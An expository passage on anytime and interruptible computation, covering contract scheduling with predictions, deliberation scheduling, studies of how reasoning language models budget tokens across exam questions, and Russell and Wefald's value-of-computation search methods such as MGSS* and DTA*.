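Most of the benefit comes from the first small increase in the worst-case ratio. Raising it from 4 to 4.5 reduces the ratio for an exact prediction from 2 to 1.5, but raising it from 6 to 10 reduces the ratio for an exact prediction only from 1.27 to 1.13.

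### Safety margins

These schedules do much worse if the interruption comes even slightly earlier than predicted. Suppose the predicted interruption is at 60 minutes and r is 4. The schedule has a 15-minute run that finishes at 30 minutes and a 30-minute run that finishes at 60. An interruption at 60 minutes gives a ratio of 2. At 59 minutes, the 30-minute run is still going, so the system has to return the result of the 15-minute run, and the ratio is 3.93. A late interruption does much less harm. At 61 minutes the ratio is only 2.03, and it takes almost another hour to reach 4.

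The obvious fix is to finish the important run a little early. With a margin of 10 per cent, a 27-minute run finishes at 54 minutes, and an interruption at 59 minutes gives a ratio of 2.19 instead of 3.93. But an exact prediction then gives 2.22 instead of 2, and an interruption before 54 minutes can still push the ratio close to 4. In general, a margin of p divides the ratio for an exact prediction by 1 − p, up to the limit of r.

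If the designer knows how large the error can be, the natural choice is a margin of the same size. For r = 4 and errors of up to about 10 per cent, Angelopoulos and Kamali prove that no schedule has a better guarantee over the whole range of possible errors than one with this margin. In their simulations with errors of at most 10 per cent, a 10 per cent margin gave an average ratio of about 2.23, compared with 2.41 for 5 per cent, 2.49 for 20 per cent and 2.85 for 30 per cent.

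A prediction can also be a set of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the interruption will fall within certain periods. With r = 4 and n correct answers, the best possible ratio is 2^(1 + 1/2^n), which is 2.83 for one question and 2.38 for two. The answers select one of 2^n doubling schedules whose runs finish at different times. A single wrong answer can select a bad schedule and raise the ratio back to 4. Angelopoulos and Kamali's more cautious method uses only n schedules and tolerates some wrong answers. With ten questions and at most one wrong answer, it guarantees a ratio of about 2.46.

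### Uncertain predictions

A forecaster may give several possible interruption times, or a probability for each. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, study both cases while keeping the worst-case ratio at 4. If the interruption will come at one of k known times, the best ratio a schedule can guarantee is 2^(2 − 1/k). This is 2 for one time, 2.83 for two and 3.17 for three, and it approaches 4 as k grows, so a long list helps little.

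When the forecast gives probabilities for the interruption time, the ratio is the average interruption time divided by the average length of the longest finished run. Whatever the probabilities are, some schedule with a worst-case ratio of 4 keeps this average-based ratio to no more than 4 ln 2 (about 2.77) plus an arbitrarily small amount. The proof uses the fact that every schedule with a worst-case ratio of 4 is a doubling schedule, if its runs are imagined to extend backwards forever, each half as long as the next. Such schedules differ only in when their runs finish, so the designer can space n of them evenly and calculate which does best under the forecast. An averaging argument shows that at least one has a ratio no higher than 4n(2^(1/n) − 1), which is 3.31 for two schedules and 2.87 for ten. For some forecasts, no schedule with the same worst-case guarantee can do better than 2.77.

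That is worse than the ratio of 2 for an exact prediction, but it can be less sensitive to errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a schedule has a ratio of 2 when a single prediction is exact and 4 in the worst case, a tiny error in the prediction can raise its ratio to almost 4. But they show that for the least favourable probability distribution, performance declines gradually as the forecast becomes less accurate.

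A schedule with a good average can still risk a bad outcome. Suppose the interruption has a 90 per cent chance of coming at 60 minutes and a 10 per cent chance of coming at 55. One doubling schedule finishes a 30-minute run at 60 minutes but has only a 15-minute run complete at 55, so its completed run averages 28.5 minutes. Another finishes a 27.5-minute run at 55 minutes, so it has that result in either case. The first schedule is better on average, but a hospital might well prefer the second.

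Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, handle such preferences with a measure from finance called conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over only the worst outcomes. Including all outcomes gives the ordinary average, and including an ever smaller share of the worst approaches the worst case. In this example, a user who considers the worst half of outcomes would already choose the second schedule, which averages 27.5 minutes against 27 for the first. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi object that fixed safety margins perform poorly when predictions are accurate. In their framework, the user instead specifies an acceptable level of risk, which determines the choice among schedules with a worst-case ratio of 4.

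### Online bidding

Some of the newest results concern online bidding, a closely related problem in which a player makes increasing bids until one reaches a hidden threshold, then pays the sum of all the bids. If the bids are fixed in advance and there is no prediction, the best possible ratio of payment to threshold is again 4, and doubling the bid each time achieves it.

In *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings*, Angelopoulos and Simon (2025) show how to find the best bids for a probability forecast when the player accepts a worst case above 4. Bids that grow by a constant factor can then be extremely inefficient, so their method searches a much larger set of strategies. They also extend it to forecasts that change during the bidding.

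Choosing the bids partly at random lowers the worst-case ratio from 4 to e (about 2.72), averaged over the random choices. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues, 2026) works out how far predictions can improve on this. By its formula, a player who accepts an average ratio of 4 in the worst case can achieve about 1.20 when the prediction is exact, compared with 2 for fixed bids. These results may not carry over directly to contract algorithms, because Angelopoulos and Kamali's proof that the two problems are equivalent is about fixed sequences.

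### Several processors or several problems

More processors reduce the cost of not knowing the deadline, because some can finish shorter runs while others work on longer ones. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the best ratio for m processors is

(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m

This is 4 for one processor, 2.60 for two, 2.12 for three and about 1.40 for ten. With m processors, the designer achieves it by assigning runs to the processors in turn and making each run (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the one before.

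More problems have the opposite effect. If one processor has to work on n problems and the user will ask for the answer to any one of them, the best ratio is 6.75 for two problems and 9.48 for three. López-Ortiz and colleagues proved the general formula for n problems and m processors,

(n/m) × ((m + n)/n)^((m + n)/m)

These ratios compare a schedule with an ideal system that knows both when the interruption will come and which problem the user will ask about. That is a harsh standard if the user wants answers to all the problems, since the ideal system could ignore all but one. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz, 2018) instead compares a schedule with a system that knows the interruption time but must also answer every problem. It describes a schedule for which such a system could not make the runs behind all the answers more than four times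 as long, however many problems there are.

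## Dividing limited time among several problems

The schedules described so far for several problems ignore how quickly each answer improves. An agent can divide its time better if it has a performance profile for each problem and knows when each answer is due. Dean and Boddy called the task of dividing time this way deliberation scheduling.

Dean and Boddy's conveyor-belt robot may have several objects in view at once, each with its own deadline, but it has only one processor. They assume that every profile has diminishing returns and that the robot's overall success is the sum of the values of its separate responses.

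### Working backwards from the last deadline

Dean and Boddy's procedure cuts the available time into short slices and assigns them in reverse order, starting with those just before the last deadline. Only one problem can still use these slices, so it gets them all. Two problems can use the slices just before the second-last deadline, and the procedure gives each slice to the problem whose profile is steeper at the amount of time it already has. One more problem becomes eligible at each earlier deadline. Shorter slices bring the schedule closer to the best possible one.

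The agent need not do the work in that order. Only the total time each problem gets before its deadline matters, so the agent can finish one problem before starting the next, beginning with the one due first.

Suppose a slow problem has the profile 1 − exp(−t) and is due after 1 second, while a fast one has the profile 1 − exp(−2t) and is due after 3 seconds. The fast problem gets the last two seconds, which reduce the slope of its profile to about 0.04. The slow problem's slope stays above 0.36 throughout the first second, so it gets that whole second. The qualities are 0.63 and 0.98, for a total of 1.61. A scheduler that worked forwards would give more than half of the first second to the fast problem, because its profile is steeper at the start, even though that problem could wait. The total would then be only 1.35.

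If both answers are due after 3 seconds, the best division makes the two slopes equal. Otherwise, moving a little time from the flatter profile to the steeper one would raise the total. If x is the time for the slow problem, then

exp(−x) = 2 × exp(−2(3 − x))

x = (6 − ln 2) / 3 ≈ 1.77 seconds

This leaves 1.23 seconds for the fast problem. The total quality is 1.744, only slightly better than the 1.727 from an equal split. The best division also depends on the total time available.

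| Total time (seconds) | Slow problem | Fast problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.77 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 3.77 | 2.23 |

When time is short, most or all of it goes to the problem whose solution improves faster, but the slower problem gets more when there is plenty of time, because the faster one soon has little left to improve.

The procedure makes other assumptions, for example that events happen when predicted and that switching between problems and carrying out responses take no time. Dean and Boddy thought some of these were easy to relax, but not the assumption that responses are independent. If the best way to handle one object depends on what the robot does with the next, separate profiles no longer describe the problem. The procedure also depends on diminishing returns. If each procedure returns nothing until it finishes, always following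 the steepest slope no longer works. The scheduler has to choose which procedures to complete, which resembles the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited size.

### Thinking while travelling

*Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (Boddy and Dean, 1989) applies deliberation scheduling to a robot courier that delivers parcels around a city. The robot can spend time improving the order of its stops or planning paths between them. In the simulated city, obstacles block a fifth of all locations, and a journey takes about three times as long without a planned path.

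The robot can plan later journeys while it makes earlier ones, so much of its planning causes no delay. The scheduler works backwards from the last journey, giving each one as much planning time as it can use. How much the robot should plan before it sets off depends on how fast it plans. If planning is quick, every journey is worth planning fully, but if it is very slow, the robot should plan only the last journey, and only while travelling between the other stops.

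The robot has to improve the order of its stops before planning the paths between them, because a path is useless if the robot no longer makes that journey. Boddy and Dean therefore calculate how long the whole round, including path planning, is expected to take for each amount of time spent on the order, and choose the amount that makes the expected total shortest.

### When one procedure feeds another

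The parts of a larger system often depend on one another. In a repair system, for example, one procedure diagnoses the fault and passes its result to another that chooses the treatment. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, gives a formula for dividing time t between two such procedures. If their profiles are 1 − exp(−at) and 1 − exp(−bt), and the quality of the result is the sum of their qualities, the diagnosis should get

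(ln a − ln b + b × t) / (a + b)

With a = 1, b = 2 and 3 seconds in total, the diagnosis gets 1.77 seconds and the treatment gets 1.23, as in the example of two separate problems.

Adding the qualities is a questionable assumption. With only 0.3 seconds, it would give all the time to choosing a treatment and none to diagnosis. If the qualities multiply instead, so that a treatment based on no diagnosis is worthless, each procedure should get about half of the 0.3 seconds. With 3 seconds, multiplying changes the division only slightly, to 1.80 and 1.20 seconds.

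Zilberstein handles dependence more generally with conditional performance profiles, which give the expected quality of a procedure's output for each combination of running time and input quality. A designer can use these profiles to work out in advance how to divide any total amount of time among the parts, which is a form of compilation. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method quickly solves every case with many parts.

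A shortcut called local compilation is often enough. It combines a procedure with the ones that feed it directly, finds the best division for every total time, and stores the result as the profile of a single larger procedure. It can then combine that procedure with others in the same way. In the example where the qualities add up, the combined profile of diagnosis and treatment is

Q(t) = 2 − 1.89 × exp(−2t/3)

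for any total above about 0.35 seconds. To add a third procedure, the designer needs only this formula and not the details of the first two.

Zilberstein, who worked with Stuart Russell on composing anytime algorithms, reports that local compilation gives an optimal result in time proportional to the system's size if three conditions hold. Better input must lead to better output, no procedure may have more than a fixed number of inputs, and the system must form a tree, meaning that no two procedures use the same intermediate result.

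The tree condition is the most restrictive. Suppose a speech recogniser has one procedure that identifies the speaker's accent and another that proposes possible words, and both use the same cleaned-up recording. The system cleans the recording only once, but local compilation would allocate time for this separately in each branch. Zilberstein describes fast approximate methods for such systems, but they do not guarantee the best division of time. In *Observation subset selection as local compilation of performance profiles*, Radovilsky and Shimony (2008) extended local compilation to choosing which measurements to take, and relaxed the condition that better input must lead to better output.

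### Plans that expire

A traveller going to the airport needs only one plan that works, but options can disappear while the traveller is thinking. A plan to take the bus is useless unless it is finished before the bus leaves. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) examines how a planning program should divide its time in such cases.

Suppose two partial plans each need five more minutes of computing and both expire in six minutes. If the program gives each plan three minutes, it will finish neither, so it should spend all its time on one of them.

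In Shperberg and colleagues' model, the program has probability distributions for how long it will take to work out each plan and when each plan will expire. It may learn a plan's true expiry time only when the plan is complete, since the last action may depend on a timetable. It tries to maximise the chance of completing at least one plan before that plan expires.

The chance that several independent plans all fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. If two plans have a 40 and a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the program can use the negative logarithm of each plan's chance of failure as that plan's performance profile. If the expiry times are known and these profiles have diminishing returns, working backwards from the last deadline gives the best schedule.

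Planning rarely has diminishing returns from the start, because at first the program usually has almost no chance of completing a plan. Shperberg and colleagues prove that dividing the time optimally is then NP-hard, even if the program knows every expiry time. Uncertain expiry times add another difficulty, because a program that reacts to failures can do better than one that follows a fixed schedule. In their example with three plans, though, reacting to failures raises the chance of success only from 75 to 75.5 per cent.

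They propose a simple rule for choosing what to work on next. For each plan i, the program finds the computing time e that gives the highest value of

−ln(1 − f(e)) / e

where f(e) is the chance of completing the plan in time if the program works only on that plan for e units of time. It gives the next slice to the plan with the highest value. The rule judges a plan that needs five minutes by what the whole five minutes would achieve, so it does not reject the plan because the first minute achieves nothing.

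Shperberg and colleagues tested the rule on simulated problems with between 2 and 100 plans, some of them based on data from a real planner. The rule succeeded 77 per cent of the time on average, compared with 60 per cent for the backward procedure, 52 per cent for always choosing the most promising plan, and 36 per cent for giving each plan equal turns. When expiry times were known, the backward procedure did nearly as well as the rule (78 per cent against 82), but when they were uncertain it did much worse (41 per cent against 73). On problems with two plans, where the best policy could be calculated, the rule was between three and seven percentage points worse than optimal.

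The rule originally included a bonus for plans that were likely to expire soon, but it performed best with the bonus set to zero. The tests covered only the scheduling problem, which a working planner would have to solve repeatedly as its search found new partial plans.

### An exam for language models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their thinking before they answer. They face a similar problem when they have several tasks and a limited number of tokens, the word fragments they read and write. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven reasoning models divide their tokens among tasks under such a limit.

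Each model took exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with 50 exams of each length. It saw all the questions and their point values at once, along with its token budget and an instruction to maximise its total score. It could answer in any order, skip questions and return to them. When it finished or ran out of tokens, it gave its answers in a separate step that did not count towards the budget. Five of the seven models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

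Fan and colleagues split each model's reasoning wherever it named a question, and counted the tokens up to the next split as effort on that question. The table shows how effort and solving order correlated with other features of the questions, averaged over the models. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is none. The figures for position are adjusted for difficulty, and vice versa.

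| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Solving order and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order, and they put less effort into later ones, especially in long exams. Point values made almost no difference. In exams with 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on 40 per cent of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash did so on only 23 per cent.

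Working through the questions in order does no harm if they are randomly ordered and worth the same number of points, provided that the model moves on when a question is not worth the tokens. Fan and colleagues therefore checked whether the models chose good questions. They gave each model every question on its own, with up to 40,960 tokens, and recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. They then ranked the questions by points per token, with failed questions at the bottom.

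In one set of ten-question exams, with random point values and the easiest questions first, the questions a model worked on overlapped with the best selection no more than chance would predict. On average, 32 per cent of the tokens went to questions the same model had failed with the large budget. The share was between 35 and 39 per cent under the other scoring schemes, with the questions in random order. Some of this waste is unavoidable, since a model may have to work on a question before it can detect that the question is too hard. A single failure also doesn't prove that the model could never solve the question.

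Question order mattered most when hard questions came first and easy ones were worth the most points. The two DeepSeek-V4 models then scored between 16 and 19 percentage points lower, on average, than on exams that put the easy questions first. The smaller models' scores changed by less than three points, and Qwen3-32B tended to work from the end of the exam towards the start.

Telling the models to plan their effort helped them cover more of the exam. With 20 questions, the smaller models' coverage rose from 40 to 54 per cent. The instruction led them to spread their effort more evenly, but not to favour the questions worth more points. They still mostly worked through the exam in order, and the correlation between effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

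Fan and colleagues also compared the exams with an equal split, in which a model answers each question separately with its share of the tokens. With five questions, four of the seven models did better in the exam, and the average score was 2.6 percentage points higher. With ten questions there was almost no difference. With 20, all seven did worse in the exam, by an average of 5 points. Poor budgeting may not explain the whole gap, because a model that sees one question at a time also can't be distracted by the other 19. A test that showed all the questions together and enforced an equal split would separate the two effects.

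I'm also not convinced by their argument that the falling correlation between effort and difficulty is a sign that models only react to difficulty once they are inside a question. They reason that a model that planned ahead would maintain or strengthen the correlation as the budget tightened. But in the deliberation scheduling example with a slow and a fast problem, the slow one gets most of the time when there is plenty and none when there is very little. A good planner might likewise abandon hard questions in a long exam. The results on point values and on the choice of questions are better evidence of poor planning.

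The pattern was even stronger in a smaller test where four of the models had to work out what short computer programs would return, with a correlation of 0.99 between solving order and position. But the 3,000-token budget was enough for only about three typical questions, so no model could have covered much of a 20-question exam. The study included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### Testing the plan separately

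A model might do badly in such an exam because it plans badly or because it fails to follow a good plan. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) test only the planning. They first have a model attempt each problem separately and record whether it succeeds and how many tokens it uses. They then show it a set of about 30 problems and a token budget, usually half the total it used before. The model has to decide which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allow for each.

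It never carries out the plan. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta calculate what the plan would have scored given the recorded attempts, and express the result as

efficiency = (score − random score) / (best possible score − random score)

The random score is the average score from attempting the problems in random order until the tokens run out. The best possible score is the highest achievable with perfect knowledge of the recorded results. An efficiency of 0 therefore means matching the random score, and 1 means matching the best possible score.

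They score every plan in two ways. If the allowances are advisory, each problem uses as many tokens as it did in the recorded attempt. If they are binding, a problem gets no credit when its allowance is too small, and the whole allowance still counts as used. For example, if a solution took 5,000 tokens, an allowance of 4,900 wastes all 4,900.

Twenty models, ten of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, had an average efficiency of 0.10 when their token allowances were advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. The models were therefore only slightly better than chance at choosing and ordering problems, and much worse at predicting how many tokens they would need. Replacing their allowances with the recorded token counts plus 20 per cent, within the same total budget, closed 89 per cent of the gap between the two scores. Giving each chosen problem an equal share of the budget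 closed 57 per cent.

The negative figure exaggerates how poorly the models did. The random order used for comparison always follows the advisory rules, so it doesn't depend on predicting how much work each problem will take. A model run with a stated limit might also shorten its work and finish in time, which a calculation from old attempts can't capture. Still, the models' allowances were worse than equal shares, which require no knowledge of the problems.

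Extended reasoning usually made the models better at solving problems but did not consistently improve their plans. It did help with one part of planning, which was leaving out questions that had no answer. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mixed in such questions, ten models left out an average of 26 per cent of them without extended reasoning and 47 per cent with it.

### Training models to budget

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to budget its tokens. The model took tests of three mathematics problems in a fixed order and could not return to an earlier problem. Before each problem, it had to either predict whether the solution would take fewer than 256 tokens, between 256 and 512, or more than 512, or skip the problem.

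The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from its own correct solutions, which Zhao and colleagues labelled with the number of tokens each had used. If the model failed a problem in all of several attempts, they labelled it as one to skip. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns to favour those that earn a reward. The model worked through whole papers with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and earned a point for a problem only if it answered correctly and had correctly predicted the answer's length.

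On test papers that put harder problems early and allowed 512 tokens, training raised the model's average score from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters and did not have this training, scored 0.49. With 1,024 tokens, training raised the model's score from 0.49 to 1.12, but OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 1.27.

Part of the improvement evidently came from better problem-solving rather than better budgeting. With 4,096 tokens, when there is much less need to ration them, the trained model still scored about 1.13 on papers of this kind and the original about 0.64. But the gap was 0.78 points at 512 tokens and only 0.49 at 4,096, which suggests that the model had also learned to ration. At 512 tokens, moving the harder problems forward lowered the original model's score by 73 per cent and the trained model's by only 14 per cent.

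The length predictions seem to help mainly when tokens are scarce. Zhao and colleagues trained another version in two similar stages that rewarded only correct answers. On papers with harder problems early, it did slightly better than the full method at 1,024 tokens (1.19 against 1.12) but clearly worse at 512 (0.68 against 0.93).

The trained model's predictions were right about nine times in ten. That is much better than the TRIAGE results might suggest, but the task is easier because the model only has to choose a broad range. It can also make a prediction come true by writing a longer or shorter solution. Because the problems came in a fixed order, the model learned when to skip one but never had to choose which to do first.

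## The value of one more computation

A designer can use a performance profile to work out how long a chess program should search, but not whether it should examine a knight move or a rook move next. Russell and Wefald (1989) addressed such choices in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* by treating each step of a search as a decision. In 1987, Horvitz had already weighed the benefits of computing against the drawbacks of delay.

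On this view, an agent should perform a computation only if it expects the improvement in its decision to be worth more than the time and other resources the computation uses. A computation that cannot change what the agent does has no value.

### Benefit and cost

Suppose an agent would take action α if it stopped now, and action α_S if it first performed a computation S. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises how Russell and Wefald's book defines the value of S:

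V(S) = U(taking α_S after S) − U(taking α now)

Russell and Wefald then separate the quality of an action from the cost of delay. The intrinsic utility of an action, U_I, is what it would be worth if choosing it took no time. If the cost of delay depends only on how long the computation takes, and not on which action follows, then

V(S) = U_I(α_S) − U_I(α) − TC(|S|)

where |S| is the duration of the computation and TC(|S|) is the cost of that much time. An ideal agent repeatedly performs the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a positive value, it takes the action that currently looks best.

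An agent that knew the utilities in this formula would have no need to compute, so in practice it has to work with estimates. It can't know in advance what its estimates will be after the computation, but it may know how likely the various results are. The expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of time, is then

E[highest estimate after S] − highest estimate now

Horvitz and colleagues use the name "expected value of computation" for essentially the same quantity, but they do not always separate benefit from cost. In their intensive-care example, waiting harms the patient only if she is in respiratory failure and needs the ventilator. The harm from a minute's delay therefore depends on her condition and on what the system recommends, so no single time cost is right. Their general formula assigns a single utility to the result and the resources spent on it together. They subtract a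 separate cost only when that utility is the sum of one part for the result and another for the resources.

### One simulated trial

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) models an agent choosing between a sure option worth 0.5 and an uncertain one worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The uncertain option's success rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so at first this option is also worth 0.5 on average. Before choosing, the agent can run simulated trials of the uncertain option.

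After s successes in n trials, the best estimate of the success rate is (s + 1) / (n + 2). One success would therefore raise the estimate to 2/3, and one failure would lower it to 1/3. The two results are equally likely. After a success the agent would take the uncertain option, and after a failure it would take the sure one, so the expected value of its choice becomes

½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12

Without the trial, it is 6/12. The expected benefit of the trial is 1/12, or about 0.083, so the trial is worth running only if the loss from running it is smaller than that.

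More simulation could not add much. If the agent knew the exact success rate, it would take the uncertain option only when the rate was above 0.5, which happens half the time. The rate would then average 0.75, for a gain of 0.25, so perfect knowledge is worth ½ × 0.25 = 1/8. The first trial provides two thirds of this.

The value of the trial changes with the value of the sure option.

| Value of sure option | Choice without a trial | Choice after a success | Choice after a failure | Expected benefit |
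|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | 0 |
| 0.4 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Sure | 1/30 |
| 0.5 | Either | Uncertain | Sure | 1/12 |
| 0.6 | Sure | Uncertain | Sure | 1/30 |
| 0.7 | Sure | Sure | Sure | 0 |

The trial is equally informative in every row. But when the sure option is worth 0.3 or 0.7, neither result would change the agent's choice, so the trial is not worth running even if it takes very little computation.

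### Simplifying assumptions

The real value of a computation depends on what the agent would compute next, and considering every possible sequence of computations is usually too slow. Russell and Wefald therefore compare single steps and value each as though the agent had to act immediately afterwards. They call this the single-step assumption, and a rule based on it is a myopic policy.

In the last row of the table, the sure option is worth 0.7. One success is not enough to change the agent's choice, but two in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4, and the chance of that is one in three. A pair of trials therefore has some value, but a myopic agent values the first trial at zero and never runs it. Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption "untenable in general", though they still base their game-playing program on it.

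They also assume that each computation changes the estimate of only one action. This makes the arithmetic much easier. Let v₁ be the estimated value of the best action and v₂ that of the runner-up. If a computation concerns some action other than the best one, it can help only by raising that action's estimate above v₁. Its expected benefit is

∫ p(x) × (x − v₁) dx, for x from v₁ upwards

where p(x) is the probability density of the new estimate. If the computation concerns the best action, it can help only by lowering that action's estimate below v₂, and the expected benefit is

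∫ p(x) × (v₂ − x) dx, for x up to v₂

For example, suppose a move in a game looks two points worse than the best one, and that searching it further would shift its estimate up or down by a normally distributed amount. If the standard deviation of the shift is two points, the expected benefit of the search is 0.17 points. If it is one point, the expected benefit is 0.008 points. Halving the typical shift makes the search about 20 times less valuable because only unusually large shifts can then change the choice.

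The distribution p describes what the agent will believe after the computation, not how uncertain it is now. Frank (1994), in *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI*, considers this one of Russell and Wefald's fundamental insights. Even when a chess position is extremely unclear, there is no reason to search for another second if doing so would leave it just as unclear.

### Choosing which position to examine

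Russell and Wefald's game-playing program, MGSS*, builds a tree of possible moves and replies, whose current end positions are called leaves. To expand a leaf, the program generates and evaluates every position one move further on. The standard alternative, alpha-beta search, examines all lines of play to a fixed depth, except those it can prove irrelevant to its choice. MGSS* instead keeps expanding the leaf whose expansion has the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the time used, and it moves when no expansion's expected benefit exceeds the penalty.

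To value an expansion, the program has to work out how a new evaluation at a leaf would affect the moves at the top of the tree. Suppose its best move, A, is worth 5. Another move, B, allows the opponent two replies, which lead to positions worth 2 and 7 to the program. The opponent would choose the first, so B is worth 2. Expanding the position worth 7 can't make B better, since the opponent could still choose the other reply. Expanding the position worth 2 might help, but it can't raise B above 7, because the opponent would then switch replies. The benefit of expanding it is therefore at most 7 − 5 = 2.

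Now suppose the two replies are worth 2 and 4. Expanding the first position could raise B to 4 at most, which is less than 5. The program can therefore ignore both positions without calculating any integrals. Tests of this kind reduce the computation needed to choose leaves.

But B might still be the best move if both positions turn out to be better than they look. MGSS* will not find this because expanding either position alone would not change the choice of move. As Frank points out, MGSS* can search only until no single expansion could change that choice. Eric Baum and Warren Smith later developed a method without this restriction.

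Valuing computations by their effect on the decision avoids one kind of wasted effort. An older program, Hans Berliner's B*, searched for proof that one move was better than all the others. Baum and Smith objected that if several moves were equally good, B* would waste time trying to separate them. A program like MGSS* would assign little value to separating them, because choosing the wrong one would do almost no harm.

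### Results in Othello

Russell and Wefald tested MGSS* on the board game Othello. MGSS* "soundly" beat an alpha-beta program and expanded significantly fewer positions, even though both programs used the same formula to evaluate positions.

*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a 1990 conference paper later put online, describes an improved version called MGSS2. MGSS2 examines the moves from a position one at a time and decides after each whether to examine another. This often saves work, because a few of the opponent's replies may be enough to estimate a position's value well.

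Suppose the opponent has ten replies, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the program. The program has examined six, and the lowest value so far is 0.2. Ordinary minimax would value the position at 0.2, but one of the other four replies may be even worse for the program. The expected value of the lowest of all ten is

(1 − 0.8⁵) / 5 ≈ 0.13

MGSS2 uses expected values like this throughout the tree, although it calculates them from normal distributions.

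Russell matched MGSS2 against alpha-beta searches that looked two and six moves ahead. The games started from random positions, and the programs took turns playing black.

| Alpha-beta depth | MGSS2 wins | Alpha-beta wins | Positions searched by MGSS2 | Positions searched by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

The small number of positions MGSS2 searched is a more important result than its scores. It searched about a fifth as many as the shallower opponent and about a sixtieth as many as the deeper one. The scores are weak evidence that it was the stronger player, because a program playing an equal opponent will win at least six games out of eight about one time in seven. Russell also set the cost of time for each match so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent.

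Searching fewer positions does not necessarily take less time. Frank notes that the running time of MGSS* grew faster than the size of its tree, and concludes that it was not competitive with alpha-beta on time. He also finds it strange that MGSS* used a careful model of its uncertainty to build the tree, but not to choose a move, which it did by ordinary minimax. MGSS2 partly addresses this criticism by replacing minimax values with expected ones.

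Both programs also have to predict how much an expansion will change an estimate. MGSS* used statistics from Othello positions, and MGSS2 derived its distributions from the same kind of data. A new game, or a new way of evaluating positions, would require new data. Russell accepts that exact formulas for the value of a computation will rarely be available in complex real-world problems. He suggests that programs could learn these values by recording how much past computations improved their decisions. Even then, somebody has to identify which features of a situation make a computation useful.

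### Finding a route with DTA*

Russell and Wefald's book applies the same approach to problems without an opponent, such as finding a route. Prasangsit (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, summarises the resulting algorithm, DTA*, which searches for a while, makes one move and searches again. DTA* scores each leaf with the A* formula, g + h, and estimates the cost of a move as the lowest score among the leaves that follow from it.

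With a suitable heuristic, these estimates can rise as the search goes deeper, but they can never fall. Searching deeper from the second-best move is therefore pointless, because it could only make that move look worse. The program can change its choice only if deeper search raises the estimate for the move it currently ranks best.

Suppose going north leads to leaves with scores of 20, 21 and 22, while the estimated cost of going east is 23. The program will switch to east only if further search raises all three northern scores above 23. DTA* starts with the leaf that is least likely to rise that far, normally the one with the lowest score. If the cost beyond that leaf stays below 23, north is still the better choice, and the program has not spent time on the other two leaves.

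If DTA* treated this expansion as its last step, the expansion's value would be zero, because the other leaves would still keep the estimate for north below 23. The rule therefore makes sense only as part of a longer search. DTA* stops when the expected benefit of further search no longer justifies the time. Russell and Wefald compared it with a simpler fixed-depth search algorithm on a sliding-tile puzzle and robot path planning. The book also covers applications in computer vision.

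The estimates in DTA* do not fit the theory very well, because they can only rise. A rational agent's possible new estimates should average out to its old one, as 1/3 and 2/3 do in the example with the simulated trial. An agent that expects its estimate of a cost to rise should raise it at once, so DTA* is comparing lower bounds on costs rather than expected costs.

### Refining a medical probability

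Horvitz's Protos narrowed its bounds on the probability of a diagnosis by solving a series of subproblems. Before each one, it estimated the value of continuing. If the value was positive, it kept computing, and otherwise it recommended the treatment with the higher expected utility.

To calculate this value, Protos needed an estimate of how quickly the bounds would narrow. Horvitz and colleagues measured the rate on a network of 37 medical variables. In a typical calculation, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds on their 17-megahertz computer. Protos treated every probability between the bounds as equally likely, so it used the midpoint if it had to act immediately.

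Suppose the bounds on the probability of respiratory failure are 0.1 and 0.5, and that the benefit of ventilation is again four times the harm, so the threshold for treatment is 0.2. If the harm counts as 1, the expected value of ventilation is 5p − 1, where p is the probability of failure. At the midpoint of the bounds, p = 0.3, the expected value is 0.5, so Protos would recommend ventilation.

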